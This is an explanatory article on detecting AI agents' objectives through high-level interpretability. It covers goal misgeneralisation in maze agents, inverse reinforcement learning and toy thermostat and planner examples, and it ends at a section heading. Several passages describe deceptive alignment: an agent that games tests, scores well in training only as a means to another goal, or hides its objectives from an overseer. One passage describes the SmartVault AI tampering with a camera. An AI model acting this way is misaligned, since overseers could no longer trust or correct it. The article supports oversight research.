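# Detecting the objectives of AI agents with high-level interpretability

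## Background on trained agents and two ways of studying their insides

High-level interpretability is an approach to studying trained neural networks. Researchers start with a question about a whole system, such as what it is trying to bring about, work out what the answer would look like inside the network, and then search for that structure. One use is to find an AI agent's objective, meaning the criterion by which the agent chooses its actions. Researchers set out the proposal mainly in forum posts between 2022 and 2024, and began testing parts of it on language models in 2025 and 2026.

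An agent here is a system that repeatedly takes in an observation and picks an action. Most current agents are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic that turn an input, such as a picture or text, into an output, such as a move or the next word. A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing each input, so they change with the input.

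*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that solves mazes. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, so one picture of a maze produces 32,768 activations at that stage alone.

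An agent's weights are not written by hand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how designers specify a training objective and a learning algorithm, which searches for weights that score well. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number that depends on what the agent did and what happened as a result. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions with better results more probable. The reward measures behaviour, so two sets of weights that produce the same actions throughout training earn the same reward, even if the computations behind those actions differ. After training, the agent's actions depend only on its weights and its input, not on the training objective.

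### The mouse and the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed what can follow from this, using a maze game adapted from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with automatically generated levels. A network sees an image of the whole grid maze and controls a mouse, which earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The original game places the cheese at random, but Langosco and colleagues put it in the top-right corner of every training maze.

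In those mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" produce the same path, so both earn the same reward. Only a maze with the cheese somewhere else can distinguish the two goals. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps the capabilities it acquired in training but pursues the wrong goal. The mouse still follows the corridors competently. If it had blundered about or got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability, which is a more familiar problem.

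Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. They call the training reward $R$ the intended objective, and the reward $R'$ that the agent appears to optimise in the new environment its behavioural objective. To decide whether a policy (a rule for choosing actions) appears to optimise anything, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The first supposes a goal-directed agent and averages over the reward functions it might be pursuing:

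$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$$

Here $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward function, and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing it would produce this trajectory. Under the rival explanation, the trajectory comes from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing, and averaging over possible devices in the same way gives $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the test environment is low but $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over the policy's runs there. To find which objectives the behaviour supports, we can use Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of $R$ given $\tau$ proportional to $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$. The definition refers only to the agent's behaviour, not to its weights or activations.

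On the same account, an agent can misgeneralise in this way only if its training is varied enough to teach it robust skills and some proxy correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. These conditions don't determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the proxy when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended objective, either because it relies on simpler features or because it gives the agent more frequent feedback.

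Location is only one such proxy. In a second maze experiment, the researchers rewarded the mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line lay on the way. The mouse chose by colour rather than shape, although the reward had not favoured either. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

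More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the top-right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The mouse got better at finding cheese in fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

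"The maze agent" is therefore a small family of networks trained with the same reward on different mazes, and later researchers have studied different members of it. *High-level interpretability* (Paul Colognese and Arun Jose, 2023) compares the two extremes. The "top-right" mouse was trained with cheese only in the corner square, and in new mazes it goes to the corner. The "cheese" mouse was trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region, and it reaches the cheese fairly consistently in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares.

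Mini and colleagues studied an intermediate network, trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse comes to a fork between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. Its failures were not random, since a simple statistical model using only three distances, such as how far the cheese lay from the fork, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the fork, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. In some mazes the mouse went to neither place. Even a network this small may therefore not have a single goal, and Mini and colleagues describe it as pursuing several depending on context.

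The task is still in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds it with fixed-size mazes and a simpler way of laying out the walls. The paper credits the underlying idea to Evan Hubinger.

Hubinger and his colleagues also introduced the term inner alignment. When a trained system optimises for something, inner alignment is the problem of making that the objective its training rewarded. If a mouse was trained with a reward for cheese but plans routes to the corner, that would be a failure of inner alignment, even though its designers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

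In deceptive alignment, a system models the training objective and scores well on it only as a means to a different objective. Such a system can look just like an aligned one during training, and its behaviour may change once good scores no longer serve that different objective.

### Starting from the parts or from the whole

Circuit-level analysis starts from the small components of a network, such as single neurons or channels, and the connections between them, and explains how they carry out a computation together. In the maze network, a researcher might take one of the 128 channels, find which features of the picture make it respond, and trace its output through each layer to the mouse's move. Enough of these accounts together would explain what the network does.

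High-level interpretability starts from a property of the whole system and identifies the structure that carries it and, ideally, what that structure contains. For the same maze network, the researcher would first ask whether the mouse is trying to reach the cheese or the corner. A mouse that goes to the cheese without wrong turns must have the cheese's location available when it chooses a path, so the researcher looks for activations that encode this location and influence the choice. The researcher can do this before working out how the network detects walls.

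In *Trying to isolate objectives*, Jose (Jozdien on the forums) contrasted the two directions, calling them low-level and high-level interpretability. He describes low-level work as trying to understand a model's small components to build up to more complex ones, and high-level work as trying to establish whether certain large structures or properties are present and what they are like. His example questions for high-level work are whether the model is performing optimisation (searching among options for those that score well), whether it is myopic (concerned only with the immediate result of each step), and, if it is an optimiser, what its objective is.

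Jose groups them together because each has "a singular answer for the entire model". That answer may still have several parts. For example, a predictive model may arrive at its predictions by simulating some situations directly and applying rules of thumb to others. The answer also need not correspond to a single place in the network. Jose allows that an objective might be one component or might be spread thinly over all the weights, in which case the result of a search could look like a heat map of the network.

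Colognese and Jose's 2023 post defines high-level interpretability more narrowly and practically, as their own top-down approach. This approach involves understanding high-level internal structures of AI systems, with objectives as the leading example, and building tools to detect them. The tools are for an overseer, the person or system that inspects an agent and can stop or retrain it. Colognese and Jose believe they share the ultimate aim of circuit-level researchers, which is to understand a model well enough to make decisions about its safety, and they expect both approaches to produce useful work.

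The older term "mechanistic interpretability" can be confusing here. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it first referred to work on circuits and that many people now use it for any study of a network's internal mechanisms. This broader sense covers both directions.

### Two related programmes

Representation engineering is also top-down, as Zou, Phan and colleagues described it when they introduced it in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They analysed patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, whereas circuit work analyses neurons and their connections. In their basic method, the researcher writes prompts that bring out a concept to differing degrees, records the model's activations on them, and fits a linear model to find the direction in which the activations vary with the concept. Researchers can then use that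 direction for "reading", which tracks the concept as the model runs, and for "control", which alters the activations to strengthen or weaken the concept. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, still divides the field into reading and control. The field does not focus on objectives in particular. Zou and colleagues applied the method to many subjects, including honesty, emotion, fairness, memorised text and an aversion to power, and a direction that tracks honesty does not show what the model is trying to achieve.

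In a 2025 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, the study of which beliefs and desires a system has. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each pairs an attitude with a proposition. One can believe that it is hot outside, for example, or want it to be. Chalmers points out that finding the concepts active in a network is not enough to identify its attitudes, since "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding the proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. On his account, a network's activations would encode the attitudes active at a given moment, and its weights would encode standing ones, like a person's belief about the capital of France during sleep.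 His long-term project is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and then the move. The search for objectives covers the goals in such a log and leaves out most of the rest. Chalmers does not require that the system have a mind, and he is willing to say that a thermostat has a goal.

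"High-level" describes the direction of the work, and the same tools serve both directions. One of the most common is the probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Someone working upwards can use a probe to find out what a particular channel carries. Colognese and Jose use probes to look for the location of the cheese because, on their account of objectives, it should be there. A high-level question can also lead to small structures. Mini and colleagues set out to learn what goals the maze network had, and ended up studying individual channels.

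## Why look for objectives, and why from the top down

The case for searching a network for its objective from the top down rests on two claims. The first is that behaviour alone is not enough to establish what an agent is pursuing, so finding out requires looking inside the network. The second is that the search should start with the objective rather than the network's circuits. A circuit researcher may well accept the first claim but think the search should start with circuits.

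### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Take a world with a finite list of states. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for arriving in each state, $P_a$ the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the same table when the agent follows its policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

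$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality means that taking a different action for one step, and then returning to the policy, never increases this total. Every $R$ that satisfies the inequality explains the behaviour, and there may be infinitely many.

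Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, like switching from dollars to cents, or adding the same amount to each never changes what the agent does. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behavior, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. The ambiguity that matters is what they call experimental unidentifiability, where two meaningfully different reward functions fit everything the observer has seen.

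A small invented task shows how this happens. A mouse starts each maze at a fork, with cheese down one corridor and a gem down the other, and the run ends when it reaches either. The discount factor is 0.9. Reward function $R_A$ gives 1 for the cheese and 0 for the gem, while $R_B$ gives 1 for the cheese and 0.5 for the gem. A mouse with $R_A$ always goes to the cheese. If the cheese is $c$ steps away and the gem $g$ steps away, a mouse with $R_B$ goes to the cheese whenever

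$$0.9^{c} > 0.5 \times 0.9^{g}$$

This holds as long as the cheese is at most 6 steps further away than the gem. With the cheese at 8 steps and the gem at 4, the cheese is worth 0.43 and the gem 0.33, so both mice choose the cheese. If the difference is at most 6 steps in every training maze, the two mice behave identically throughout training. But if the cheese is 12 steps away and the gem 2, the mouse with $R_A$ still goes to the cheese, while the mouse with $R_B$ takes the gem, because for it the cheese is worth 0.28 and the gem 0.41.

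Watching more training runs would not help distinguish $R_A$ from $R_B$. In the Bayesian calculation that Langosco and colleagues use, each run is as probable under $R_A$ as under $R_B$, so the observer's relative confidence in them never changes.

An observer also has to assume something about how an agent's goals lead to its actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines three common assumptions. Under the optimality model, the agent always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, it takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the best total reward still available after that action and $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent balances gaining reward against keeping its choices random.

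Skalse and Abate then ask when a wrong assumption still leads to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The optimality model is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds, provided the agent has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. But none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the environment.

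The fork maze shows why the discount factor matters. Suppose the mouse takes the gem at 2 steps over the cheese at 12. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the gem is worth at least 0.35 times as much as the cheese, while one who assumes 0.99 will conclude that it is worth at least 0.90 times as much. Skalse and Abate note that it can be difficult to establish afterwards which discount factor produced a policy. However, their results require exactly the same optimal policies, so a slightly wrong discount factor may do little harm, and they leave that case for later work. They also show that a reward function inferred in one environment may recommend the wrong actions in an environment with different dynamics, even if the observer's assumptions about the agent were correct.

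The right assumption about how goals lead to actions is difficult to learn from the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) recounts a 2018 theoretical analysis by Armstrong and Mindermann of a learner that infers the goal and its link to action together, preferring the simplest combination. They found that some degenerate solutions always remain. For example, a mouse that reaches the cheese might want cheese and be competent, or want to avoid cheese and be perfectly incompetent.

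Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume for their main theorems that the observer can see the quantity the agent maximises, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. The observer still does not know the agent's world model, its representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions.

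Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, $Z$, takes one of two values, and $Y = 1$ means a good result. Someone proposes using the AI on patients whose other medication fixes $Z$ at a value that 40% of the training patients had. Two world models fit the training data equally well. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Even with the same goal and the same record, the AI would therefore choose opposite treatments depending on which model it had learned.

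Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the training data can narrow this down. Let $\Delta$ be the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 over treatment 0 for the new patients. Its lowest possible value is

$$\min \Delta = P_1(Z=z, Y=1) + P_0(Z=z, Y=0) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the training probabilities under each treatment. The data show what happens to patients who had this blood pressure anyway. The AI's world model might predict anything for the rest, so the bound assumes the worst about them. The same calculation for treatment 0 over treatment 1 gives $-0.8$. The observer can rule out a treatment only if one of these numbers is above zero, which requires the new condition to have been common in training. If the observer and the AI know only that something about $Z$ will change, the bound drops to $-1$ and the observer can rule out nothing.

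If goal misgeneralisation is possible, the observer doesn't know what the agent is maximising either. Behaviour puts no limit on $\Delta$ without some assumption linking the agent's proxy to the intended goal. Bellot and colleagues get a weak limit by assuming that the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the intended goal is. The two bounds become $-0.64$ and $-0.82$.

These results support looking inside the agent, because the missing facts are about its internals. But they also show a limit to what we can learn from an objective. An overseer who correctly read the medical AI's goal would still need to know something about its world model to predict which treatment it would choose.

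### What designed experiments can settle

An observer who can choose the environments does much better. In the fork maze, one run with the cheese at 12 steps and the gem at 2 distinguishes $R_A$ from $R_B$. Amin and Singh generalize this into a procedure for an observer who can set up any environment on a fixed list of states. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The observer repeatedly halves the range of possible values for $\alpha$ to find the value at which the agent is indifferent, which gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. With $d$ states, the number of environments needed to get every reward to within $\epsilon$ grows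 only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only move the walls of a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged at least one square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, worked well for identifying the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also found that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, help to resolve the ambiguity for agents that value some randomness in their choices.

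The positive result requires full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments and run the agent in them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), who list these conditions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think they are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

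Their own experiments show one way that behaviour stays ambiguous. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid towards a goal square. In one version the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Its path could reflect either some preference for keys or a mistaken expectation that it would need one.

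Deceptive alignment is a more serious problem for this approach. An agent that can recognise a test may choose whatever it expects the testers to approve of, in which case better-designed mazes would not reveal its objective.

The strength of the behavioural argument therefore depends on the agent. Researchers can run the maze mouse in thousands of mazes, and it does not know that they are testing it. Its behaviour exposed its preference for the corner. The argument is much stronger for a capable agent that might recognise tests, or whose worst choices would come up only in situations that nobody can safely stage. Looking inside such an agent still requires assumptions, though, because reading a goal from activations requires a theory of how goals appear there. An error in that theory could be as misleading as a wrong discount factor.

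### An overseer who can see inside

Colognese describes oversight as a relationship between an agent and an overseer. The agent receives observations and robustly steers its environment towards a set of target states. The overseer watches the environment and the agent's inputs and actions, knows the agent's architecture, and can inspect its weights and activations during both training and deployment. To stop or retrain the agent, the overseer has to identify and judge the agent's target before the agent reaches it. Colognese assumes that internal evidence would persuade the overseer to act.

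Colognese often assumes that the agent has a world model and can plan, since he is mainly concerned with agents capable enough to be dangerous. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives this assumption some theoretical support. It proves that if an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of how the environment responds to its actions. The guaranteed accuracy improves as the goals get longer, and the theorem guarantees nothing useful for agents that pursue only one-step goals. The result is about the policy as a whole, so it doesn't show that the network stores its world model in a separate place where an overseer could find it.

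An agent must use some information about its target to reliably pick actions that lead to it over actions that don't. The agent chooses before the outcome occurs, so this information must be inside the agent before then too. Colognese calls it internal target information. In a thermostat, it is the stored number for the desired temperature. Without that number, the thermostat could not decide between heating and cooling, however accurately it measured the room. In an agent that plans by predicting the outcome of each option and scoring it, the information is in the evaluation function, which does the scoring.

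This is a good argument that the information exists, but not that anyone can read it. The top-right mouse might need only a general tendency to go up and right, spread over many weights, with nothing that resembles a picture of the corner. Colognese expects target information in an arbitrary neural network to be extremely hard to detect and interpret, and says his research aims either to find methods for doing so or to show that it is too difficult.

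The argument also doesn't establish how much time the overseer has. A target acquired in training is present throughout deployment, but an agent may also form new objectives as it works, perhaps as a means to something else. Colognese's overseer therefore has to keep monitoring. It also has to catch a deceptive objective early, because a sufficiently capable agent might learn to make its objectives unreadable.

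Colognese also assumes that an agent will escape the overseer's control only if it has an objective corresponding to that outcome. This leaves out accidents. An agent with a harmless objective could cause a disaster because it has a false belief about what its actions will do, and inspecting its objectives could miss the danger.

### Objectives and latent knowledge

Colognese and Jose see objective detection as a possible substitute for solving a broader problem, how to get a model to report what it knows when humans can't check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) pose this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and illustrate it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose AI protects a diamond. For each possible sequence of actions, a predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. A second model, trained on human judgements, rates the forecasts, and the AI carries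 out the sequence with the best rating. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't forecast what the camera will show.

Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases where humans know the answer. This has the same difficulty as the fork maze, because two different reporters could give the same answers in training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's knowledge, while the human simulator gives the answer a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading.

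With a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge, an overseer could ask about anything the agent knows. Colognese and Jose hope that knowing only a small part of that, the agent's objective, would be enough for strong oversight. Their target is smaller but less clearly defined, because researchers are still working out what would count as an agent's objective. Christiano and colleagues deliberately avoid questions about what the AI is "trying" to do. They ask about plain facts in the outside world that people already understand, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room.

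The SmartVault also shows why reading an objective may not be enough. Its objective is to choose the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly. An overseer could read this objective perfectly and find nothing alarming, because the evidence of danger is in the predictor's knowledge of the tampering. The overseer would need to read at least some of that latent knowledge as well.

Colognese treats judging a target as a separate problem, a version of outer alignment, which means specifying a goal that is good. The agent might represent its target in concepts with no human equivalent, or the target might leave out facts that the overseer needs. A forecast of the outcome could also look better than the reality, like a video of people who were forced to smile. As a fallback, Colognese suggests running only agents whose targets the overseer can evaluate, and shutting down any agent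 that starts to pursue something else. This might restrict the overseer to agents with simple targets. Even an overseer that could recognise every bad target would still need a way to produce agents with good ones, either by writing objectives into them directly or by finding a training process that selects for good objectives.

### Where the search should begin

Colognese and Jose prefer to start with the objective partly because they think that identifying large structures purely by building up from small ones is slow, and that it is probably more efficient to understand first what one is looking for. Work on the maze network offers some support. Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese, and changed where the mouse went by editing activations, without first explaining the whole network. But that network is small and its task has one conspicuous object, so we can't infer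 how much time the approach would save in a large language model.

A top-down search also directly addresses the overseer's question of whether to stop this agent. Even a complete account of how the mouse detects walls wouldn't answer that question.

Colognese and Jose's remaining reason is that findings about circuits may apply only to the kind of network studied. Any agent that steers towards a target needs information about that target, whatever its architecture, so a theory of objectives could outlast today's networks. So far the idea has transferred better than the tools. Arghal and colleagues looked inside a language model for the location of its goal, as Colognese and Jose had done in the convolutional maze network, and found an approximate representation of it. But Colognese and Jose had used linear probes, and the language model encodes its map of the grid non-linearly, which requires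 a different kind of probe. They had also relied on knowing that the maze network processes an image in a fixed order, with perception first and choices of action later, which they consider far too coarse a guide for more complicated models.

The case for starting from circuits is that a top-down search needs the right concept before it begins. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied seems to have several goals, so a researcher who looked for a single objective could get a neat but wrong answer. Colognese and Jose's first detection method requires the overseer to know the possible targets in advance, such as cheese or a red gem, so it would miss a target nobody had thought of. And when a top-down search finds nothing, the researcher can't easily tell whether the agent has no objective or the definition was wrong.

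Circuit researchers make smaller claims and can check them one at a time. Someone who thinks a channel detects cheese can change that channel and see whether the later layers and the mouse's move change as expected. If the claim is wrong, the researcher can discard it and keep the others. This work can also turn up components that nobody was looking for. But a researcher with a complete circuit diagram would still have to decide which part of it, if any, counts as the objective. Starting from circuits postpones that conceptual problem, though the researcher may be better informed by the time they face it.

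*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes unsolved problems in both directions, which it calls reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineers still lack a dependable way to split a network into components. Their most popular method, sparse dictionary learning, represents activations as combinations of rarely active features, but these combinations don't reproduce the activations exactly. Researchers who start from concepts have to know in advance what to look for, and their probes may pick up correlations that the network does not use.

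In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures progress on concrete tasks and tries simple methods first. This approach is close to Colognese and Jose's view that research should begin with the question an overseer needs answered. It gives less support to their plan to develop a theory of objectives and then build detectors from it, because the team wants frequent experimental checks and is not committed to any particular method. If a researcher can learn an agent's goal by questioning it or reading its written reasoning, a more elaborate method adds little. By that standard, a theory of objectives is useful if it helps researchers find targets that simpler methods miss.

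## What counts as an internal objective

Researchers have to decide what counts as an objective before they can search a network for one. Colognese and Jose define an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to select actions that lead to the target outcome.

The target outcome is the state of the world that the agent's actions tend to bring about, such as the "cheese" mouse reaching the cheese. The action-selection mechanism is whatever process inside the agent uses its information to choose actions. It may compare many options, follow learned rules of thumb or do both, and the actions may be single moves or whole plans. The criterion is what makes the mechanism favour some actions over others. In a chess program that searches through possible continuations, it is the function that scores positions.

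The word "uses" means that if a maze network's activations encode a gem's position but this doesn't affect any move, the gem is not part of the objective. "Internal" excludes the designers' intentions and the reward function, which is part of the training code.

Colognese sometimes treats "internal target information" as another name for the objective. It helps to draw a slight distinction between them, because a criterion can involve more than information about the target. For example, a mouse comparing routes to the cheese must also account for its current location.

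The words "lead to" in the definition are a problem when the agent is mistaken about its surroundings, because its actions may then not lead to the target it is pursuing. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from their language model's activations and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches may be luck, since the decoded map is imprecise, but they suggest that many of the agent's errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a different goal. It therefore seems better to read the definition as covering actions that would lead to the target if the agent's world model were correct.

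Colognese and Jose accept that "criterion" and "action-selection mechanism" are fuzzy notions that fit some agents better than others. Colognese tried them on two imaginary agents simple enough to work through by hand, a thermostat and a maze planner.

### A thermostat

The thermostat receives the room's temperature $T$ and either turns on a radiator or turns on the air conditioning. Its target temperature is $T^*$. Between the input and the two outputs is a layer of two hidden units:

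$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(T^* - T), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(T - T^*)$$

Each hidden unit multiplies the input temperature by a weight, adds a fixed number called a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If $T^* = 20$, $h_1$ has a weight of $-1$ and a bias of 20, while $h_2$ has a weight of 1 and a bias of $-20$. The outputs $o_1$ and $o_2$ copy the hidden units. The thermostat turns on the radiator if $o_1$ is at least as large as $o_2$, and the air conditioning otherwise. At 17 degrees the outputs are 3 and 0, so the radiator comes on. At 23 degrees they are 0 and 3, so the air conditioning comes on.

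An overseer could find the target of this network by reading its biases. But suppose someone multiplies the incoming weights and the biases by 3, and divides the outgoing weights by 3:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(60 - 3T), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3T - 60), \qquad o_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}h_1, \qquad o_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}h_2$$

At 17 degrees the hidden units are now 9 and 0, and the outputs are still 3 and 0. The two networks behave identically at every temperature. The new one contains the numbers 3, 60 and ⅓, some of them negative, and no parameter equals 20. Yet the size of the bias divided by the size of the weight is still 20, because the two terms cancel at 20 degrees, where the choice flips.

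Colognese says that any non-zero factor would work, but only a positive one leaves the outputs unchanged, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(kx) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ fails for negative $k$. With a factor of $-1$, the outputs at 17 degrees become 0 and $-3$. The thermostat still turns on the radiator, and its other choices also happen to stay the same. Applying $-1$ to $h_2$ alone, however, would make both outputs 0 at 23 degrees, and the thermostat would turn on the radiator in a hot room.

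Colognese concludes that it is better to think of the target information as lying in the function that maps the thermostat's world model, here just the temperature reading, to its actions. Infinitely many settings of the weights and biases implement that function. An overseer can find the target in all of them by working out the temperature at which the thermostat's action changes, but would miss most of them by looking for the number 20.

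Even then, the overseer needs to know what the input means. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too low, the network still uses the same criterion, switching at a reading of 20, but its target outcome is now a room at 22 degrees.

The rescaled thermostat is also relevant to an experiment in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025). Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, whether linear or non-linear. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, and connect this with multiple realisability, the philosophical point that very different mechanisms can produce the same function.

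The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the two tasks call for different behaviour, the weights must contain the difference. The classifier may have failed because the difference is hard to read from raw weights, just as 20 is hard to find in a list of the thermostat's parameters. These networks also only sorted data points, so they had no outcome to bring about. Multiple realisability is still a problem for training a detector on one network and using it on another.

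### A maze planner

Colognese's other agent plans its route. It sees an image of a maze containing a mouse, a yellow star and a red gem, and considers every sequence of moves up to some length. For each sequence, its world model predicts where everything would end up, and an evaluation function scores the result. The agent carries out the sequence with the highest score. The evaluation function is

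$$V = -(|m_x - s_x| + |m_y - s_y|)$$

where $(m_x, m_y)$ is the mouse's position and $(s_x, s_y)$ the star's. It also receives the gem's position, $(g_x, g_y)$, but ignores it. With the mouse at (2,3) and the star at (5,7),

$$V = -(|2-5| + |3-7|) = -(3+4) = -7$$

A plan scores 0, the highest possible value, if it ends on the star, and $-1$ if it ends one square short.

This function ignores walls, which doesn't matter if the agent considers plans long enough to reach the star, because one of them will score 0. An agent that could look only a few moves ahead might walk into a dead end beside the star and stay there. An observer might then conclude that its objective was to reach the dead end, even though it had the same evaluation function as the first agent.

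A small network can compute $V$ with four hidden units, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The weights into these units are 1 or $-1$ for the mouse and star coordinates and 0 for the gem's. In the example, the units take the values 0, 3, 0 and 4, and the output is minus their sum. The weights don't store the star's location, which the network receives as input with each new maze. They only determine that the agent compares the mouse's position with the star's rather than the gem's.

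To discover the target, an overseer can search for the inputs that maximize $V$. With the star fixed at (5,7), $V$ is highest when the mouse is at (5,7). The agent could be trying to reach either the star or that particular square, so the overseer moves the star to (1,4), and the best position for the mouse moves to (1,4) as well. Moving the gem doesn't affect the best position. The target is therefore the mouse being at the star, wherever the star is.

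To do this, the overseer must first find the part of the network that computes $V$, recognise its output as a score, and work out what its inputs stand for. Colognese expects detecting this structure and recognising it as an evaluation function to be the hardest part. The overseer also has to know how the rest of the agent uses the score. If the agent chose the plan with the lowest score, the same $V$ would make it run away from the star.

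The planner is easy to retarget. If someone exchanges the star's weights with the gem's, the function becomes

$$V = -(|m_x - g_x| + |m_y - g_y|)$$

With the gem at (8,1), the mouse's starting position now scores $-(6+2) = -8$, and the best plans end at the gem. The world model is unchanged, so the agent predicts the results of its moves as well as before. Colognese's post describes the exchange as one between the mouse's weights and the gem's, but that would make the function measure the distance from the gem to the star, which is 9 here wherever the mouse goes. Every plan would score $-9$, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

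Swapping the star's and gem's coordinates before they reach the evaluation function would also send the mouse to the gem, but only exchanging the weights changes the criterion.

The toy agents show what detection would involve in a favourable case, but they don't establish what a trained network contains. Colognese stipulated that the planner would have a separate world model, evaluation function and search, and whether real networks separate them is an empirical question. Other accounts of objectives imply that detection will often be harder than in the toy agents.

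### Objectives that point outside the agent

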